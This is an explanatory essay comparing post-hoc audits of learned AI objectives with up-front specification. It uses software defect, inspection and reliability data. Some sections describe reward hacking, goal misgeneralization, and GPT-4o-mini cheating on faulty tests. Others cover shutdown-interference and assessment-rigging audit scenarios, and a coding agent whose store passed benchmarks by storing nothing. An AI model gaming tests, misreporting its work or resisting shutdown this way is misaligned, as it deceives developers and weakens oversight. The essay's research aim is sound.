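# Can auditing a learned objective after training replace specifying it better?

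## What is being compared: audits, specifications and learned objectives

Developers often train AI systems on objectives that nobody has fully written down, then inspect the trained system for signs that it pursues something they did not want. Engineers in older fields more often begin with a specification, a statement of what a system should do, then build to it and judge the system's behaviour against it. Most AI developers do some of both. But writing a better specification is slow and can look hopeless, so developers may be tempted to train on a rough objective and rely on the inspection to catch whatever went wrong. Whether that works depends on what the inspectors examine and what kind of error they have to catch. Software engineers have faced a similar choice for decades and have counted how many defects their reviews and tests find, so their field is a natural place to look for evidence.

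### From human comparisons to a chat model

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes specification in machine learning as conveying to a system what its designers want from it. Designers usually do this with a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or answer, and the system is trained to raise that score. For chess, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a short rule that ignores draws and assigns 1 to every won position, −1 to every lost one and 0 to everything else. The rule doesn't need to mention protecting the queen, because a player cares about the queen only as a means of winning.

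Nobody has managed anything comparable for a good conversation, so developers of chat models use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The result is the policy, which is the trained system viewed as a rule for choosing answers.

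Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. One answer gives the right year in five words. Another gives the wrong year inside two fluent paragraphs, and most of the people comparing them, who have no reason to look the date up, pick the fluent one. The reward model has to assign scores, r, that make such choices likely. In the common recipe, which Van Roy sets out, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

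P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

and developers tune r until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73 per cent, a lead of two about 88. If people prefer long, confident answers often enough, the fitted scores will favour length and confidence, and the policy will drift the same way.

Developers put up with this because the alternative is to write the preference down, and people mostly can't. Lambert traces the technique to problems that are hard to specify because an individual's preferences are often hard to express. Even a physical chore can be hard to specify. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that should move a mug across a room, reasonably quickly, without breaking anything. That wish is the ideal specification. The designer has to turn it into a design specification, a formula with a bonus for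 keeping clear of other objects and penalties for slowness or a wrong placement. The robot's actual behaviour is the revealed specification, and it may match neither. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper on software written by AI agents, add that people judge a concrete case more readily than they state the rule behind it. People also form some preferences only after they see the finished system work. For example, a manager may realise that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure refund.

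A small error in a reward function can cause a large loss in true return. Van Roy gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a starting state worth 0, must pass through an intermediate state worth −1, and then reaches a goal worth some large amount M before returning to the start. Suppose M is 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the start at each step. A full circuit then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or nearly 1 per step. Now suppose the reward function instead assigns the intermediate state M/20, or 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress. An agent that stays there earns 5 per step under the faulty reward, compared with about 1 for completing circuits, so training favours staying. Its true return is −1 per step, the worst available. This is an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the stated objective through behaviour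 its designers did not want.

Learned rewards are prone to this error because people choose partly based on what they expect to happen next. Van Roy recounts an experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People comparing clips of play liked progress up the ladder, and the trained policy climbed to the top and stayed there.

### The reward model and the policy can fail separately

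"Learned objective" can mean what a reward model scores highly or what a trained policy pursues. An auditor can examine either. To test the reward model in the bridge example, she might give it pairs of answers that differ only in length and check whether the longer one scores higher. To test the policy, she would ask it questions and study its replies, or examine its internals. A length bias in the reward model would largely explain why a policy rambles, but a sound reward model does not guarantee that the policy trained on it is sound.

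Suppose the reward model scored every answer just as its makers would on reflection. Suppose also that users who mentioned a date in the training questions always happened to have it right. A policy that repeats the user's date and a policy that gives the true date would then earn identical scores throughout training. The two policies would give different answers when a user mentioned a wrong date.

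Researchers have seen this happen in simpler systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an agent in the game CoinRun that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. During training, collecting the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learned to head for the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a bad order, the agent followed it, still avoiding obstacles competently. It did far worse than if it had moved randomly, even though its inputs included each penalty. The paper defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but behaves in a way that fits some goal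 other than the intended one, despite correct feedback in training. This definition concerns only behaviour, so a system can meet it without representing a goal internally. Training on more varied levels fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but someone has to anticipate which variety will matter.

People's goals can differ from what their brains would reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes observes that the brain's reward system would score an addictive drug highly, yet many people refuse to try one because they do not want to become addicted. Such differences make it harder to predict an agent's aims by reading its reward function.

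In a chat model it can be hard to tell whether the specification or the learned objective is at fault. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the human judges comparing answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model was doing what its training rewarded. The transcript looks the same either way, but the first problem calls for a wider range of training questions and the second for new instructions to the judges.

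In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so a program could pass only by treating that test as a special case. With a prompt urging it to pass regardless, the model cheated 28 per cent of the time. The researchers discarded every cheating answer, inspected the rest by hand, and trained the model on the honest ones with the urging prompt removed. The model then cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. About a third of the honest answers included reasoning that stated an intention to pass the tests, and the model seems to have learned that preoccupation. An auditor who checked only which outcomes the training reinforced would have found nothing wrong. The result comes from one coding task and a variant of it, however.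 GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same data, and the researchers do not think the mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models.

### Inspecting afterwards and building to be correct

A post-hoc audit inspects a reward model or policy for unwanted objectives after training. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with the narrower term "alignment audit", which means a systematic search for hidden aims in a model that seems well behaved. Audit methods differ a good deal. In *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), researchers at Imperial College London infer a range of reward functions that could account for a trained language model, and report how uncertain the inference is.

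Other auditors observe how models behave in staged situations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 16 scenarios in which an automated auditor, itself a language model, gave other models a chance to weaken some control over themselves. In three scenarios the model could interfere with its own permanent shutdown, and in four it could rig an assessment that would decide whether it stayed in use. Another model graded each run from 1 to 10, with 7 or more meaning that the audited model had attempted or carried out a clear violation. Beam's developers caution that the grades measure how often a model takes an opportunity in a constructed scene, not whether it would do so in deployment or could succeed against live controls.

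Correct by construction is a way of developing software that prevents defects through precise specification and checks at each step. *Correctness by Construction* (2005), a presentation by Praxis High Integrity Systems, a software company that worked this way, lists three principles: keep defects out at every stage, remove any that get in as soon as possible, and say things only once. Academic authors often use the name for something stricter. *Flexible Correct-by-Construction Programming* (2022) describes a method in which programmers first state what must hold before and after the program runs, then refine that statement into code under rules that preserve correctness at every step. The alternative is to write the program first and try to prove it correct later, which tends to be tedious because the program wasn't written with the proof in mind.

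Correct-by-construction development therefore includes plenty of inspection. Unlike auditors of a trained model, its inspectors have a precise specification to check against, and they begin before the product is finished.

### Three gaps, and a store that stored nothing

Krentsel and colleagues offer a framework that fits both practices. They start from the ordinary loop of software development, in which a person or an AI agent revises a program, P, until an evaluator, E, accepts it. The evaluator may be a test suite, a code review or a proof. It judges P against written requirements, R, under a model, M, of the conditions in which the program will run:

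E(P, R, M) = pass

(M does not refer to a language model.) That line leaves out people's intent, I, and the real world, W. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want (I) and what the specification says (R). The model gap is the difference between the conditions assumed in checking (M) and those met in use (W). The evaluation gap consists of violations of the stated requirements, under the assumed conditions, that the check misses, such as a bug that no test triggered. All three gaps weaken assurance, the justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use.

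Their main example comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). In that work, AI agents wrote key-value stores, which are simple databases that save each piece of data under a key and return it on request. The agents tried to make the stores run faster on a standard benchmark. After about a dozen rounds without progress, one store ran about six times faster. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that should have fetched stored data.

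The benchmark computed every value from its key and a small seed by a fixed rule. Instead of storing the values, the agent's program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value for each request. Every byte it returned was correct, so it passed the correctness tests, and the seeds were small enough for it to fit the whole workload in memory. The program would have lost a customer's own data, which follows no such rule.

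Krentsel and colleagues find two gaps. First, the requirements omitted the store's duty to keep whatever data a client gives it. Few people would think to write that down, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they had not. Second, the benchmark used predictable values, which misrepresented the real world. Fixing either gap would leave the other in place. For example, unpredictable test values would bring the benchmark closer to real use, but the requirement would still be missing.

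The evaluation gap played no part. The program met its requirements under the assumed conditions, so a proof would also have succeeded. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a mathematical specification, covers every run that the model of the environment allows, so it closes the evaluation gap if the proof checker is sound. It cannot close the other two gaps, and some real programs have been proved to meet the wrong specification. The exceptions are small, closed problems. For example, if an 8-bit adder only has to return the right sum, modulo 256, for each of the 65,536 pairs of inputs, the requirement and the model can both be exact. The gaps return if its timing or power consumption also matters.

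An audit can expose any of the three. The reviewer who read the store's code was in effect auditing it, and caught a fault that both the requirements and the tests had missed. The reviewer knew what a store is for and was suspicious of a result that looked too good, and neither the requirements nor the tests contained that knowledge. Krentsel and colleagues doubt that adding more automated reviewers would achieve the same, since reviewers who work from the same requirements, assumptions and tests share the same blind spots. An audit that finds no faults also doesn't prove that there are none. Auditors sample behaviour, so they can miss even the kinds of violation they are looking for. Their scenarios are also only a model of deployment, as noted in the caveats about Beam, and they recognise a breach of an unwritten wish only if someone thinks to object to it.

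The framework carries over to the chat model fairly well. A reward model that favours length misstates what people want, which is a requirement gap. If users always have their dates right in the training and test questions, that leaves a model gap. If the finished policy gets dates wrong on the kind of question the testers planned for, and their sample misses it, that is an evaluation gap. Proof is not much help, since nobody has a mathematical statement of what a good answer is. Learning that statement from data doesn't remove the difficulty. A reward model is a predictor fitted to people's past judgements, and Krentsel and colleagues object that such a predictor could match every recorded judgement and still diverge on cases nobody has judged.

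### What "substitute" could mean

People who hope that audits can substitute for specification may mean quite different things. The strongest version is that audits make better specification unnecessary. Developers would train on whatever rough objective they have, inspect the result and fix what they find. For this to work, audits would have to catch nearly every serious departure from what people want, including wishes nobody has stated, and developers would need a lasting fix for each problem found.

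A more modest hope is that audits reduce how much specification is needed. Developers might specify the cases where a mistake would be grave and rely on audits for the rest. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much trouble an hour of auditing prevents compared with an hour spent on the specification. The answer could easily differ between a mistake that appears in one conversation in ten and one that appears only in rare circumstances.

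Audits may also find errors that people then use to improve the specification. "Substitute" is an odd word for this, since the result is a better specification, but much actual practice works this way. Krentsel and colleagues base their recommendations on such a loop. When a deployed program misbehaves, its owners first diagnose the gap. For an ordinary defect, they correct the program and add a test. For a requirement gap, they revise the requirements and add a check to enforce them. For a model gap, they revise the assumptions, tests or monitoring. In a small example from Liu and colleagues, they asked an agent for a store with an 8 GB memory budget and got one that filled all 8 GB while idle and crashed within 30 seconds, because no one had mentioned leaving headroom. After they added a line about headroom, the same agent left roughly 15 per cent free.

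AI developers run the same loop with less tidy results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for those behaviours and renewed its work on fixing or removing training environments that encourage them. Developers can also correct the reward model or the written specifications that some now publish for their models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers retrained a reward model against the specific exploits they had found, then trained a policy on it again. The policy's reward kept rising, but its score on a separate benchmark rose and then fell, as it had with the old reward model.

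## How many defects software reviews and tests find

Software companies can measure how well their checks work with defect removal efficiency, the share of known defects that developers find and remove before release. According to *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Jones, 2011), a team records each defect it finds during development, then adds those that customers report in the first 90 days after release. If the team found 90 defects and customers reported 10, the efficiency is 90 per cent. The International Software Benchmark Standards Group, which collects similar data, stops counting after 30 days and so gets higher figures.

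Capers Jones, a consultant who began this work at IBM in the 1970s, gives approximate American averages from more than 13,000 projects. He counts defects per function point, a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users rather than on its lines of code.

| Where the defect began | Defects per function point | Delivered to customers | Share removed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
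| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Coding | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Documentation | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Faulty repairs | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| Total | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

Developers remove coding defects far more effectively than requirements defects, which are errors in the statement of what the code should do. For every 5.00 defects that people introduce, 0.75 reach customers. Requirements defects make up 1.00 of those introduced (20 per cent) and 0.23 of those that reach customers (31 per cent), while coding defects fall from 35 per cent of the total to 12 per cent.

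### A chain of four tests

Of the 17 kinds of testing Jones lists, 14 each find, on average, less than half of the defects present. Formal inspections do much better, finding an average of 85 per cent of defects in code and 87 per cent in designs. In a formal inspection, several people separately read a finished document or piece of code, meet to combine their findings, and give the author a list of defects to fix.

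Weak tests can still add up. Jones works through an application of 1,000 function points that starts with 5,000 defects. Its developers run unit tests on small pieces, function tests on whole features, regression tests on things that used to work, and system tests on the complete product. He assumes that 7 per cent of repairs introduce a new defect. With his percentages, and rounding to whole defects, the chain goes like this:

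| Test | Share found | Defects found | New defects from repairs | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | 38% | 1,900 | 133 | 3,233 |
| Function | 40% | 1,293 | 91 | 2,030 |
| Regression | 35% | 711 | 50 | 1,369 |
| System | 42% | 575 | 40 | 835 |

The developers find 4,479 of the 5,314 defects that ever existed, or 84 per cent. Jones gives 85.32 per cent, but his running total contains an error. He subtracts the new defects introduced by repairs at three of the four stages and ignores them at the fourth, when he should have added them at every stage. If repairs introduced no defects, 701 would remain instead of 835.

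Jones then adds a formal inspection before the tests, and the efficiency rises to about 98 per cent. He also gives this second project fewer initial defects, repairs that introduce fewer new defects, and more effective tests. The inspection still accounts for most of the gain, since adding it alone to the original series of tests, with his assumption that it removes 85 per cent of defects, leaves about 175 defects and gives an efficiency of roughly 97 per cent.

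All this assumes that each check finds its usual share of the remaining defects. That may be optimistic, since defects that have survived three rounds of testing are presumably harder to find than those found in the first.

Jones's figures also need some caution because he earned his living advising companies on software quality, and his project data are proprietary, so outsiders can't see how he chose the projects or counted their defects. A more serious problem is that the denominator includes only defects that somebody found. If the team in his simple example found 90, customers reported 10, and another 20 lay undiscovered, the true efficiency was 75 per cent, not 90. Undiscovered defects always make the measured efficiency too high. The error is probably worst for requirements, because a customer who wants something that nobody thought to specify may ask for it as a new feature instead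 of reporting a defect.

### Experiments with known faults

An experimenter who already knows every fault in a program doesn't have this problem. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, used four small programs containing 34 known faults. Most were the original programmers' own mistakes, and the experimenters added some others. The 74 participants were 42 advanced students and 32 professionals who wrote software for satellite ground support. Each of them checked three of the programs, using a different technique on each:

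- Code readers worked out what the code did without running it, then compared that with the specification.
- Functional testers chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and checked the results.
- Structural testers chose inputs that would run every statement in the code, and saw the specification only afterwards.

Participants found half the faults in a program on average, though individual results ranged from none to all. Code reading and functional testing each found about 55 per cent of the faults, while structural testing found 41 per cent. Code reading beat the other two techniques by 16 percentage points among the professionals, even though the professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs. Years of experience were only slightly related to the number of faults found.

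The professionals thought they had found 75 per cent of the faults, but they had found 50 per cent. Code readers judged their own performance fairly well, while functional testers' estimates bore no relation to their results. A team that relies on its testers' estimates could therefore stop testing much too early.

The inputs testers chose made only 68 per cent of the faults visible in the program's output, and the testers noticed only 70 per cent of those, so they found about 48 per cent of all the faults. They missed the other 30 per cent of the visible faults even though the evidence was on the screen, and an auditor reading a model's replies can miss evidence in the same way.

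Participants ran 97 per cent of the statements on average, and those who ran a larger share found no more faults. One reason is that testers can't run a statement that a programmer forgot to write. In 44 per cent of cases, structural testers found none of a program's faults of omission.

The participants worked alone for a few hours on uncommented programs of under 400 lines, so a trained team with more time ought to do better. But Basili and Selby also made the task easier by leaving out faults in the requirements and specifications, so every participant could treat the specification as correct.

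### What more inspectors add

Jones's figure of 85 per cent for code inspections is for a formal team process. Robert Glass, reviewing the research in a column for Communications of the ACM, cites estimates that a single inspector finds 26 or 33 per cent of errors. If each inspector found 30 per cent, independently of the others, three would find 66 per cent, and it would take seven to pass 90 per cent. Glass also writes that study after study has shown inspections can find 90 per cent of errors before anyone runs a test. Both claims could be true if the inspections that find 90 per cent use better methods, but ordinary teams of two or three are unlikely to reach 90 per cent.

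Porter, Siy and colleagues tested whether extra reviewers find more defects on a live project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone-switch software (*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, 1997). In 88 inspections over 18 months, they randomly varied the number of reviewers on a team (one, two or four) and the number of teams inspecting each piece of code (one or two). Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Adding a second team helped only when each team had one person, and two pairs did no better than one pair.

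This is odd, because reviewers reading alone seldom found the same defects, and the median overlap was zero. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger teams dismissed some real defects in their meetings, since four-person teams rejected more of the issues that individuals had raised. The small number of defects found may also be part of the explanation. Reviewers found about 12 per thousand lines, or three or four in a typical piece of 300 lines, so two people could easily have none in common. The researchers had hoped to use the overlap to estimate how many defects everyone had missed, but too often the reviewers' lists had no overlap.

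Only 13 per cent of the issues that reviewers raised while reading on their own were faults that would affect how the program worked. About half were false alarms, and most of the rest concerned style or readability.

NASA's inspection records don't clearly favour large teams. Shull and Seaman (2008), in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, gathered data on 2,529 inspections from 81 projects. Inspections with the recommended number of participants found 14 defects on average, compared with 7 for the others, but they found fewer per page and per hour of work, so they may have covered longer documents. Keeping to the recommended reading pace raised the number of defects found per page, but it also took more hours to find each one.

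The Lucent experiment is the better evidence on team size because Porter and colleagues assigned team sizes at random, while NASA's managers chose their own. However, the Lucent result comes from one project and a regular pool of 11 reviewers. Neither source lets us determine what share of all defects the inspectors found, and Porter and colleagues state that they never knew the total.

Inspectors' knowledge may matter more than their number. Glass describes a study in which Rifkin and Deimel taught inspectors to understand the code they were reading, whereas the standard course taught them how to run an inspection. Customers then encountered 90 per cent fewer errors than under the standard approach. It would be good to see this striking result repeated.

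### The cost of late repair

The usual argument for early inspection is that a defect costs more to fix the longer it stays in the software. Michael Fagan, who developed formal inspections at IBM in the 1970s, came to software from hardware, where an error in a finished chip meant scrapping the batch. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), he recalls estimates that fixing defects took 30 to 80 per cent of all development effort. Inspections take 20 to 30 per cent of the effort in the first half of a project, but Fagan, who runs a company that sells the method, maintains that they save more than that later.

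Porter and colleagues call the usual argument for inspections simplistic because it ignores delay. One release of Lucent's switch software could require 1,500 inspections, each with at least four people who had to be free at the same time. In their experiment, the median inspection took 21 working days from the author's request to the last repair. With two-person teams, requiring authors to fix all the defects found in one session before holding a second doubled the median wait for the final meeting from about 10 days to 20, with no reliable increase in defects found. The researchers dropped that plan as too slow after only four inspections.

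Even so, the argument for early repair is strongest when the mistake is in the requirements. Designers, programmers and testers all build on the requirements, so a correction made after testing may force each of them to redo work. Each extra repair can also introduce a new defect, and in Jones's chain repairs add 314 defects.

### When the requirement is wrong

A defect count gives a misspelt error message the same weight as an error that could destroy a spacecraft. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz compared safety-related errors, meaning those with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, with other errors in the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She counted 87 safety-related errors for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. Engineers had caught these before deployment, but only during integration and system testing,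 and Lutz wanted to know why they were found so late.

She traced each safety-related error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely. In about half the faults, the software did something other than what its requirements called for. In others, an operation was missing, such as a check that incoming data were reasonable, or the conditions that controlled the software's decisions contained wrong values. Most of these faults arose because someone failed to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing altogether. Faults at the interfaces between the software and other parts of the spacecraft instead came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between programmers and the systems engineers who knew the hardware.

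Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to start with inadequate requirements, while other errors more often start in design. Requirements account for a smaller share of defects overall. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the programming language Spark, collects three estimates of the share of defects that begin in requirements and specifications, which are 9, 20 and 30 per cent. In change requests that NASA (2016) analysed, faults in coding, interfaces and integration were about as common as faults in requirements and design, or more common. These findings are compatible with Lutz's if requirements mistakes are a minority of defects but cause a disproportionate share of the harm. However, Lutz's evidence for that disproportionate harm comes from two spacecraft and includes only errors that somebody caught.

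Ordinary testing is poorly suited to catching such mistakes. A tester works out the expected answer from the written requirement and compares it with the program's output. If the requirement is wrong and the program follows it, the two match. The Spark textbook gives the example of a specification that tells an autopilot to keep the aircraft upside down in the southern hemisphere. Programmers could prove that their software will flip the plane over on its way from the United States to Brazil, and a tester working from the same document would record the flip as a pass. A missing requirement is even harder to catch, because the tester has no expected answer and no reason to write the test.

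In practice, a tester who knows anything about aircraft would object. The textbook also notes that tests derived from a specification cannot directly show that it is right, but testers who know the field often spot errors in it as they work. Something similar probably happened with Voyager and Galileo, where integration and system testing combined the software with the parts around it, so engineers could see where its assumptions failed, whatever the documents said.

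People who inspect requirements have no earlier document to check them against, so they compare the text with what they know of the users and the hardware, and one passage with another. They can find contradictions and vague wording this way, and sometimes omissions. Fagan saw the need for these inspections at IBM, where people signed off requirements because the deadline had arrived and rarely had a clear understanding of what they contained. The inspection teams he describes can include users, testers and marketing staff as well as programmers. He considers requirements harder to inspect than code but thinks the benefits can be larger.

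Jones puts the average efficiency of formal requirements inspections at 78 per cent, with a range from 50 to 90. Like his other figures, this one can't count needs that neither the inspectors nor the customers have noticed yet. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, write that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements into deployment and beyond. Lutz's earlier advice, which allows for this, is to look for hazards early and to write requirements for "defensive design", which covers how the software should check its inputs and respond to unexpected conditions.

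Before training a chat model, developers could similarly inspect the instructions they give to the people who compare answers. InstructGPT's judges were told to put helpfulness first. A reviewer who read that instruction and thought of a user planning to steal from a grocery store could have raised the problem before anyone compared answers.

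## How much confidence testing alone can give

Counting defects gives only a rough idea of how reliable a program will be. A program with one fault that every user meets daily is less reliable than one with a hundred faults that nobody triggers. To measure reliability directly, engineers run a program on inputs like those it will meet in use and record how often it fails. For critical software they hope to see no failures, and then have to decide how much confidence that result justifies.

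### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each test is an independent draw from real use. The program passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the luckier such a run would be. The usual 95 per cent bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 1 in 20 chance:

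(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

If a program passes all n tests, an engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that is one failure in 1,000 uses. The same bound applies when an auditor samples 3,000 of a chat model's replies and finds nothing wrong. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/n.

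For programs that run continuously, engineers count hours instead of tests. Flight-control software may need a failure rate below one per billion hours. Showing this by testing, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need 340 years.

### Which safety levels testing can support

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, each a band of failure rates. It has one scale for functions that act on demand, such as shutting down a reactor, and another for functions that run all the time. The table takes the bands from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. It also shows how much failure-free experience an engineer needs to be 95 per cent confident that a function meets the looser end of its band, using figures from *Practical Statistical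 Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands needed | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

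For functions that act on demand, testing can in principle support all four levels, as long as engineers can simulate a realistic demand quickly. For continuous functions, 100 copies could supply the hours needed for level 1 in about four months, and 1,000 copies could supply those for level 2 in the same time. Levels 3 and 4 are out of reach before release. Ladkin and Littlewood, however, warn of significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone from level 2 upwards.

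The standard recommends development methods but doesn't require developers to show that their software achieves the failure rate for its level. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has shown an assessor that software achieved its target rate.

Engineers did run tests on this scale for the system that protects the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the system was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The tests available before licensing were intensive but did not represent real demands, so experts had to weigh them together with an analysis of the code and evidence about how it had been developed. They agreed that this evidence supported only one failure in 1,000, which proved acceptable once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant. Supporting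 the original figure with 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers later ran a test of that kind.

### Trend lines and back-up programs

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid so much testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With ten copies running at once, which they thought was about as many as budgets usually allow, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average.

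Reliability-growth models are meant to make better use of the testing that developers do anyway. Developers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. The failure rate usually drops with each repair, and a model fits a curve to these rates to predict the next one. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the rate about fourfold. At ten inputs a second, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that testers could expect to wait 340,000 years to see it. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even for a system that handles only one input a minute, tested at a thousand times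 its normal speed, the waits were 19 to 66 years.

Littlewood has a different objection, which applies even to modest targets. The last repair may have introduced a fault worse than the one it removed, and this could not be predicted from the earlier trend. He thinks the conservative course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the repair.

Redundancy looks more promising, because it works well for hardware. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same run is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours, yet testers would only have to show that each version fails less than once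 in a million runs.

The calculation is useless if the versions don't fail independently. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure in any hour at anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. (The true ceiling is nearer 1 in 200, since the vote fails only when at least two versions fail.) To narrow the range, testers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than if they failed independently, but testers could still watch the system for 100 years and probably not see a joint failure. Experiments therefore can't show that versions of an extremely reliable program fail independently, though they can show that versions of an unreliable one fail together.

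### Why separately written programs fail together

Knight and Leveson had already tested the independence assumption on programs that failed often enough to measure. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two American universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a carefully checked reference program.

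Six of the versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. Two or more did so 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision, comparing cosines gave wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two arrangements in which they do. Similar training doesn't seem to explain these shared mistakes, since in Knight and Leveson's preliminary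 analysis each one appeared in versions from both universities.

Versions can also fail together without containing the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 in a million. But even when neither programmer influenced the other, both versions fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 100, which is 1 in 10,000 of all inputs and a hundred times the rate under independence.

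Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their experiment, in which the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines) and all solved the same problem. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

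Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents from five product families, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three languages, was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points are nearly in a straight line, that circle is enormous and a much smaller one will contain them.

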